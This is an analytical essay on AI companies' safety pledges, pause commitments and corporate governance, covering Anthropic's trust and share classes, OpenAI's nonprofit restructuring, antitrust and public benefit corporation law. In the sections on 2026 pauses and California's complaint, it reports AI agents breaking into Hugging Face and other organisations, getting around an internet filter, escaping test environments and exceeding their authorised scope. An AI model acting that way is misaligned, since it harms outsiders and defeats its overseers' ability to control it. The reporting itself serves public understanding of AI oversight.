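Competition was also easy to foresee in 2023. A promise to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when rivals were close, which is also when outsiders would most need it. Anthropic's experience therefore looks like a case of time inconsistency, where a promise that seems sensible when it is made no longer seems so when it has to be kept. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens.

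In Anthropic's defence, it withdrew the promise openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. A company that left the promise on its website while privately planning to ignore it would have misled people more. And if Anthropic is right that a lone pause would make the world less safe, keeping the promise would have been a mistake. This defence is weaker because Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake when it made that judgment.

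### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that looks much easier to check. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it said it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and four years to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year later, after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The magazine relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has never published figures that would confirm or refute the report.

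Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have meant less than many people assumed. It covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so the team's promised share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of it after three years. The promise also didn't specify how much the team would get each year, so managers could refuse a request without clearly breaking it.

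Anthropic changed its promise in public, through a procedure it had described beforehand. OpenAI apparently let its promise lapse through a series of internal decisions, which outsiders learned about only because people left or talked to reporters. A number in a promise therefore helps little unless someone outside the company can measure it.

### The pauses that did happen

Both companies did stop some of their work in 2026, after their systems attacked outsiders. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

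Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it wrote that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A broader pause at OpenAI followed in September. An agent in training got around an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set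 no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Earlier rules probably didn't require most of this. By then, Anthropic's policy called for a delay only in the two situations involving competitors, and a badly configured test wasn't one of them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, was more relevant. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, and in August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level for hacking. That rule may explain part of what OpenAI did, but it doesn't require a pause of any particular length.

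The pauses count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run, so the interruption can't have been ruinous. But these pauses were much easier to justify to investors than the one Anthropic had promised in 2023. A company whose models break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop. The 2023 pledge was supposed to produce a pause before anyone had been harmed. Pausing afterwards can't undo irreversible harm, such as the theft of a model's weights.

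### The competitor problem

An invented example shows why a longer pause is harder. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. The numbers are each company's gain, counting both profit and its share of the danger.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

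A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory.

A penalty for racing solves the problem if it is greater than 1 and applies to both companies. If only A faces the penalty, A holds back, B races, and A gets nothing. Anthropic feared that its own pledge would put it in A's position.

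However, the companies might be in a different situation. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner would also suffer if something went badly wrong. Each company then prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth:

2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

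Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. In this version neither company needs to punish the other, but each needs good evidence of what the other is doing. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards would make sense here.

Holding back is much harder with more competitors. Suppose company A has five rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of holding back, and holding back works only if every company does it. The chance that all five rivals hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so A races even though it expects each rival to hold back.

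Neither version includes the effects on everyone else. A pause by one company could be worthwhile for the public if it reduced the danger even a little, so Anthropic's argument requires the stronger claim that pausing would do no good or would make things worse. Whether that claim is true depends on how careful the remaining companies are and whether a pause by a leading company would persuade governments to act.

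### Amodei's proposal and the antitrust obstacle

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

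*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes how the evaluators would have "employee-like access" and check whether companies were keeping their safety commitments. This would help in the second version of the example by raising *p*, but it wouldn't be enough in the first, because a company that knows its rival is holding back still gains by racing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to require companies to fix what the testers find.

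Other executives had different ideas. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one. Elon Musk wanted the leading American and Chinese companies to test each other's models before release. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a coordinated pause and argued that each company should be responsible for deploying its own systems safely. Days later he said that if laboratories can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026).

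Coordinating the pace of progress could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever their purpose. Safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled against the association and said that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

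Companies that agreed to admit evaluators or share information about dangerous behaviour would probably have an easier time in court, since neither limits what they sell. An agreement to delay the next generation of models would be much riskier. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers or competitors can still sue for triple damages. Each company may lawfully hold back on its own, but when A does this in the example, it ends up with nothing. If both held back, each would get 3, but they would risk a lawsuit by agreeing to do so.

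Congress could remove the obstacle by exempting safety agreements, or make them unnecessary by imposing the same requirement on every company. Companies may lawfully lobby for such a law together. OpenAI supports a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators. An exemption would risk letting companies use safety agreements to keep prices high or newcomers out.

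### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that a White House task force later set deadlines for the four commitments:

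| What each company must set up | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An internal safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| A partnership with an outside evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | 31 January 2027 |
| An independent committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

All four concern how a company organises itself, and none requires it to delay or withdraw a model. The evaluators and committees would do most of the checking, while the task force would track the deadlines. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

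The deadlines still make the Accord easier to check than a general promise to be careful, because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an evaluator. It is harder to find out whether the evaluator has any influence. The Accord depends heavily on this president's interest in it, since he or his successor could dissolve the task force without asking Congress.

### The Dumfries House Principles

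King Charles III hosted AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and on 4 December he launched ten principles that grew out of the meeting. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks with participants (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed.

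Several principles bear directly on what later generations will be able to decide. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern". Another is that people must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and not merely approve whatever a machine recommends. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a further principle, that developers and those who deploy AI should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

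The text is much weaker as a commitment. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Freedom Bunker reports that the principles include no enforcement or duty to report, and leave issues such as self-replicating AI systems to international agreement. Reports differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories, while Freedom Bunker says that none has formally signed. A company accused of breaking the principles could therefore deny that it had promised to follow them.

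### What a pledge achieves if its maker can withdraw it

Pledges give outsiders something to compare with a company's behaviour. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that people could later quote the Dumfries principles back at the companies. This works better when the promise is precise. Critics could show exactly what Anthropic had dropped because it had once described a specific trigger and a specific response. The risk of such criticism also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises next time. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask for a strong argument that the models are safe. It is harder for outsiders to show that the company has failed to meet that standard.

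A pledge can also change how a company works. Anthropic's policy requires it to investigate employees' reports of violations, protect those who make them and give the board quarterly updates. Staff with regular clearance can read the full Risk Reports, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Unlike future generations, employees can see what the company is doing now and can resign or speak out, so they may be the best enforcers of such a policy. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

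Public goals may help safety teams compete for money and staff inside the company. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had met two of its Roadmap goals by starting work on two ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards. These achievements are modest and don't show how much danger was avoided, but a company in a hurry could easily have postponed the work.

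Anthropic's board approved dropping the company's best-known promise even though the company knew this would bring accusations of bad faith. The people most offended were those who followed AI safety closely, and a company can survive their disapproval if its customers and investors don't share it.

The 2023 pledge may have its most lasting effect through laws, because Anthropic's board can change the company's own policy but can't repeal a statute. GovAI says that company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

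## Can a nonprofit parent or a trust hold an AI company to its purpose?

A board that can drop a pledge will probably do so once the directors decide it harms the company. Some founders of AI companies have therefore tried to control who the directors are and whom they serve. OpenAI put a charity in charge of its business, and Anthropic let a trust with no financial stake choose most of its directors. Both companies have since changed these structures substantially as they raised more money.

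### A charity that needed investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted it to benefit humanity without having to make a financial return. A nonprofit has no shareholders to demand dividends. Its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can sue them if they don't. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states.

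In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough or careful enough, and the Charter gave no outsider a right to make OpenAI stop competing.

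Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a related promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), under which a company would agree in advance to give away a large part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Suppose world output is $110 trillion a year and a company promises half of any annual profit above 1% of that. It would owe nothing until its profit passed $1.1 trillion, and at a profit of $2 trillion it would owe $450 billion.

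OpenAI's profit cap needed a nonprofit to receive the surplus, whereas any company could adopt a windfall clause. Both are easy to promise while profits large enough to trigger them seem unlikely. Both are also vulnerable to the power-shift problem, because by the time the money is due, the company that owes it may be richer than most of the governments whose courts would have to collect it.

### Why Altman came back

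In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power: it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and he returned to the job five days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

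OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Sam Altman and no duty to increase profits for investors. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. If they had gone, the nonprofit would still have controlled its company, but the people most likely to build AGI would have been building it for Microsoft, a company with ordinary shareholders.

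The directors explained very little, which gave the staff few reasons to take their side. A board that could point to a specific danger might have kept more support. But many employees also held valuable equity, as TIME notes, and stood to lose money if the company collapsed. A board that wanted to stop a profitable project for safety reasons would face the same difficulty, because it can dismiss a chief executive but can't force anyone to work for the successor.

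### The bargain of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. In the recapitalisation that October, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. It also received about 26% of the shares, and a warrant to get more if the share price rises very steeply. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

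California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans and negotiating over them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) mentions concessions on three matters: OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and stay in California. The terms that OpenAI accepted from the two states included these:

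- On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the company's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

These conditions are stronger than a pledge because OpenAI can't drop them by itself. But at the time of the recapitalisation, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Largely the same people were supervising the business and running it, which makes the conditions weaker in that respect than they look.

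How much the nonprofit lost when the cap was removed depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. In a simplified, hypothetical version of the cap, investors are paid first and can receive at most $1 trillion in total, and the nonprofit gets the rest. If the company is worth *V* trillion dollars, the nonprofit gets *V* − 1 trillion under the cap (or nothing if *V* is below 1) and 0.26*V* trillion as a shareholder. The nonprofit does better under the cap only if *V* is above 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

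| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The shares are worth more to the nonprofit than the cap if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, but less if it comes to own a large part of the world economy, which is the situation the cap was meant for. The warrant would narrow the difference. OpenAI's reason for the change was that it needed much more money than investors would provide on the old terms.

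OpenAI and the attorneys general could also agree to change the conditions. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked for this. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*, so the attorneys general may have to answer such a request soon.

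### Musk sued too late

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, arguing that they had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given money. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late.

The law sets time limits on lawsuits because evidence fades and people come to rely on arrangements that nobody has challenged. The limit usually runs from when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the harm. OpenAI publicly announced its capped-profit company in 2019, five years before Musk sued. Once the jurors found his claims late, they didn't need to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, so the verdict doesn't show whether the change was lawful.

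Time limits on lawsuits make it harder to hold an organisation to its purpose for decades. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps. Someone who sues over the first step may not be able to show much harm, but by the time the harm is obvious, the deadline may have passed. People who haven't been born can't sue in time, so they depend on attorneys general, who have a duty to protect charitable assets but must also consider budgets, elections and many other cases.

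### California's complaint

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment, failed to follow its own policies, and answered his subpoenas with little more than public material. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

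The case rests on two general laws, neither of which depends on OpenAI's charitable purpose. Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of its Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Bonta could have brought much the same case against a company with no nonprofit parent. The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs do not mention the October 2025 conditions, although the same office had negotiated them, and a judge could decide the case without settling what those conditions require.

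The condition about model releases would not have helped much in July, because the agents were running experimental models that OpenAI had not released. A committee's power to halt a release would have applied too late.

The complaint also shows how voluntary promises can acquire legal force. A company may withdraw a promise to use certain safeguards, but a state can sue it for deception if it tells the public that the safeguards are in place when they aren't. This gives companies a reason to tell the truth about their safeguards, but less reason to have good ones, since they can also avoid such a suit by making no claims about them.

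### Anthropic's trust

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's Charter. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of putting a charity above the company. The trust owns a special share that lets it choose some of the directors. It is supposed to have five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and are experts in subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trustees choose their own successors.

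Anthropic's trust had chosen one of the company's five directors by late 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elected most of the board.

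His caution was reasonable. By October the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The vacancy left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats, which was not a majority. If the board split evenly, Amodei, as chief executive, could break the tie.

While OpenAI was in turmoil in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can only choose directors, who could then vote to dismiss him. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she could see it happening at Anthropic too. If Israel was right, the trust could do very little about a chief executive determined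 to ignore it.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In the registration statement it filed with the US securities regulator, Anthropic set out five classes of share. Only one is for sale to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes what each class can do:

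| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The trust | Only the election and removal of its own directors |

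The founders' share was added after the first confidential draft of the filing, which left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share has no expiry date, and its weight adjusts automatically so new shares don't dilute it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use it. If the founders can't agree, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

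The founders own much less of the company than they control. Their holdings listed by Financial Express total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, or roughly an eighth of the company. Those shares carry votes in addition to the 50.1%.

The arrangement can end if the founders leave. If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days in a row, another 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would keep its right to choose directors, and the Class A shareholders would decide the rest. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This would slow a hostile takeover, since a buyer could replace only about a third of the board each year.

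### The seventh seat

The trust elects three of the listed company's seven directors by itself, and the founders' majority decides the election of another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. HeadTopics expects the founders to control that committee. The usual description, that the trust elects four of the seven directors, includes this seventh director in the trust's count.

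Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one party controls the election of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority of its directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the nominating committee. The trust's formal power over the board has therefore helped give a founder a say in choosing the trust's fourth director.

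Suppose the trust's directors want to delay a model and the founders' directors don't. If everyone votes as expected, each side has three votes and the seventh director decides. The committee can reject any nominee who seems likely to side with the trust, and the trust can refuse to nominate anyone else. If both do so, the seat stays empty and the board is tied. If the listed company has kept its earlier rule for ties, the chief executive wins.

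Real directors may be less predictable. They owe duties to the company, not to whoever chose them, and a test result might frighten a founder's ally. The trust can also replace its own three directors at any time. It has enough power to raise objections and obstruct some decisions, but it probably can't force a delay if the founders all oppose it.

### Which votes could end the trust's powers?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described two ways to change it. In most cases, the trustees would agree on changes with the board or the other shareholders. As a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

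Shortly before the listing, the company's charter contained only the first kind of route. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. loops infers that the power to override the trustees must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Fortune called the investors' power to end the arrangement a "kill switch".

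For the listed company, thezvi concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. This makes the employees' shares important. The shares give no right to profits and no vote on ordinary business, but they do carry a vote on special matters. Employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

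The exact percentage required matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the founders held 50.1% of the votes on the trust, as they do on general matters. They would need about a third of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, and about 70% of them to reach an 85% threshold. The actual figures must differ, because the employees' special shares don't vote on general matters.

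Giving employees this role makes some sense because they know what the company is doing, while the trustees can see only part of it. But in 2023 OpenAI's staff, who had money at stake, used their influence to bring back a chief executive whom the board had removed. Linking votes to charitable pledges reduces that conflict of interest without removing it, since an employee who has promised shares to a cause still wants them to be worth a lot.

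### Computing contracts and safety rules

Anthropic's amended filing of November disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. About $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, The Tech Portal reports. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, counted around $450 billion of seven-to-ten-year cloud computing agreements in an earlier draft. Anthropic can't cancel most of these agreements, and must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage".

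Its safety policy is much easier to leave:

| | Safety policy | Computing contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Who can undo it | Anthropic's board | For most contracts, Anthropic only with the supplier's agreement |
| At what price | Criticism, and perhaps some resignations | Payment for computing power it doesn't use |
| Who would enforce it | Nobody with legal power, unless Anthropic misleads people about it | The suppliers, in court |

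The difference matters most if Anthropic has to choose between them. Its commitments are almost seven times the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of sales. Anthropic therefore needs its sales to keep growing quickly, and a long delay to its best models would make this much harder.

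A short delay looks affordable. Anthropic could have paid the next 12 months of commitments from the money it already had, and the listing brought in about $79 billion more. During a pause, it could keep selling its existing models and use idle computers for safety research. Amazon and Google, its largest suppliers, might also agree to easier terms, because each holds a stake worth more than $100 billion and would not want to ruin the company. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because rivals would release better models in the meantime.

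Suppliers who are also shareholders could push an AI company away from its purpose. Google and Amazon hold some non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic, according to thezvi, which limits their formal influence. But Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 and still played a large part in Altman's return.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise is broader but less precise than the company's written policy, which requires delay only in certain situations. Amodei can withdraw the promise without anyone's consent, whereas Google can demand its $111 billion even if Anthropic's leaders change.

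### What a public benefit corporation must do, and who can sue

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This allows its directors to give up profit for safety but doesn't oblige them to do so in any particular case.

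Another rule protects directors when someone objects to how they struck the balance. The law treats them as having done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that at least one person of sound judgment would approve, a condition that few decisions fail.

A Delaware court applied this protection in July 2026, in the first such ruling about a change of control. Two large lenders had gained control of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, and some shareholders claimed that the committee reviewing the deal had breached its duties. The court dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not alleged enough to overcome the protection. It also held that directors of such a corporation don't have to get the highest price for it, as Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains.

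Directors of an AI company could therefore turn down a rich but reckless buyer without breaking the law. They could probably also sell to that buyer if they had carefully considered the public benefit and concluded that the sale was worth it, so the law leaves the decision largely to their judgment.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the listing price, 2% of Anthropic's existing shares were worth more than $20 billion, so before the listing hardly anyone but a few very large investors could have sued. Now about 24,100 shares are enough. A charity or a group of worried employees could qualify, but so could a shareholder who thinks the directors have sacrificed too much profit.

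This law requires directors to consider the interests of people affected by the company, but those people can't sue under it. OpenAI's conditions go further. On safety questions, its directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests rather than weigh them against other things, and an attorney general negotiated the terms and could try to enforce them. Anthropic's structure may be better in other ways. One author, in a paper discussed by Fortune, prefers it to OpenAI's but doesn't think Anthropic has solved the conflict between mission and money.

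A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware's default rules, the board and a majority of the voting shares can convert it into an ordinary corporation, although its charter may require more. Anthropic has tried to prepare for the loss of the trust. According to The Standard, if the trust's share passed to someone with no duty to its mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions about the company's public benefit. But those duties would be as flexible as before, and nobody independent would choose the directors who carry them out.

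### How much flexibility is too much?

Anthropic says it plans ahead in this way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This is reasonable. The company told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, and people who design something new usually get parts of it wrong. The type-shift problem also applies to trustees as well as to the companies they oversee. The trustees choose their own successors, so if they became careless, or somebody captured the trust, shareholders would have no ordinary election in which to remove them.

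Anthropic defends the founders' share by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make them less eager for profit than most owners. Their control also protects the company from investors who might want it to cut spending on safety. Anthropic warns in the filing that its decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

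Critics answer that the people the trust most needs to restrain have the power to override it. The founders run the company and face the same competitive pressure that led Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. HeadTopics reports that Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

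Others object to what Anthropic is building, whoever controls it. The day before the listing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). They worried about AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself. Better rules for electing directors would not satisfy them, because a trust that worked perfectly might still approve of the company's plans.

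If the structure can help, how quickly it can be overridden may matter as much as how many votes that takes. Anthropic could keep its failsafe but require a year's delay and publication of the trustees' objections before any change took effect. Shareholders could still correct a trust that had gone badly wrong, but they couldn't take away its powers during a dispute over whether to release a particular model. OpenAI and the attorneys general could accept a similar delay before weakening the 2025 conditions, which would give employees, journalists and legislators time to object.

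## What have laws, courts and public offices secured for future people?

AI companies' promises are only a few years old, but governments have been making promises to future people for longer, mostly about the environment. Several have now been through changes of government. They include public offices that represent future generations, a German constitutional ruling on the climate, and a French law on nuclear waste.

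### Israel's commission

In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created an internal Commission for Future Generations. A parliamentary committee chose its head, Shlomo Shoham, who had been a legal adviser to the Knesset. He could comment on bills in areas such as the environment, natural resources and science. He could also initiate bills, according to a World Future Council paper about the commission (2016). The council is a foundation that promotes such offices.

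The commissioner's power to delay bills probably mattered more. If a bill has to pass by a deadline, a commissioner can kill it by asking for time to study it, so its sponsors have a reason to negotiate. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* cites the World Future Council's argument that this gave the commission an informal veto. Such influence is hard to measure, because a minister who expects trouble may change a bill before anyone else sees it.

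The Knesset shut the commission down in 2006, after five years. FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainability, quotes a researcher who attributes the closure to the commission's cost and to legislators' feeling that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One legislator objected that it went beyond supplying facts and told them what was morally good or bad. The legislators who resented the commission had the power to close it, and nobody outside parliament had a right to stop them.

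### Hungary's commissioner

Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as its first commissioner for future generations in 2008. He ran an independent office that investigated complaints about environmental damage, commented on bills and took part in court cases. In an interview with The Solutions Journal, his office named a planned military radar station above the city of Pécs as one of its two largest cases. After years of protests and litigation, the government built the station elsewhere. Fülöp's office had opposed the station, but local residents had also campaigned hard against it, so it is unclear how much difference he made.

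The independent office ceased to exist on 1 January 2012, when parliament merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one institution, AJBH. According to AJBH's own account, *The Role of the Ombudsman*, Fülöp became a deputy to the general commissioner and resigned that year. Converge, a European research project, reports that the deputy was left with a staff of four and that even the original office had limited influence on legislation.

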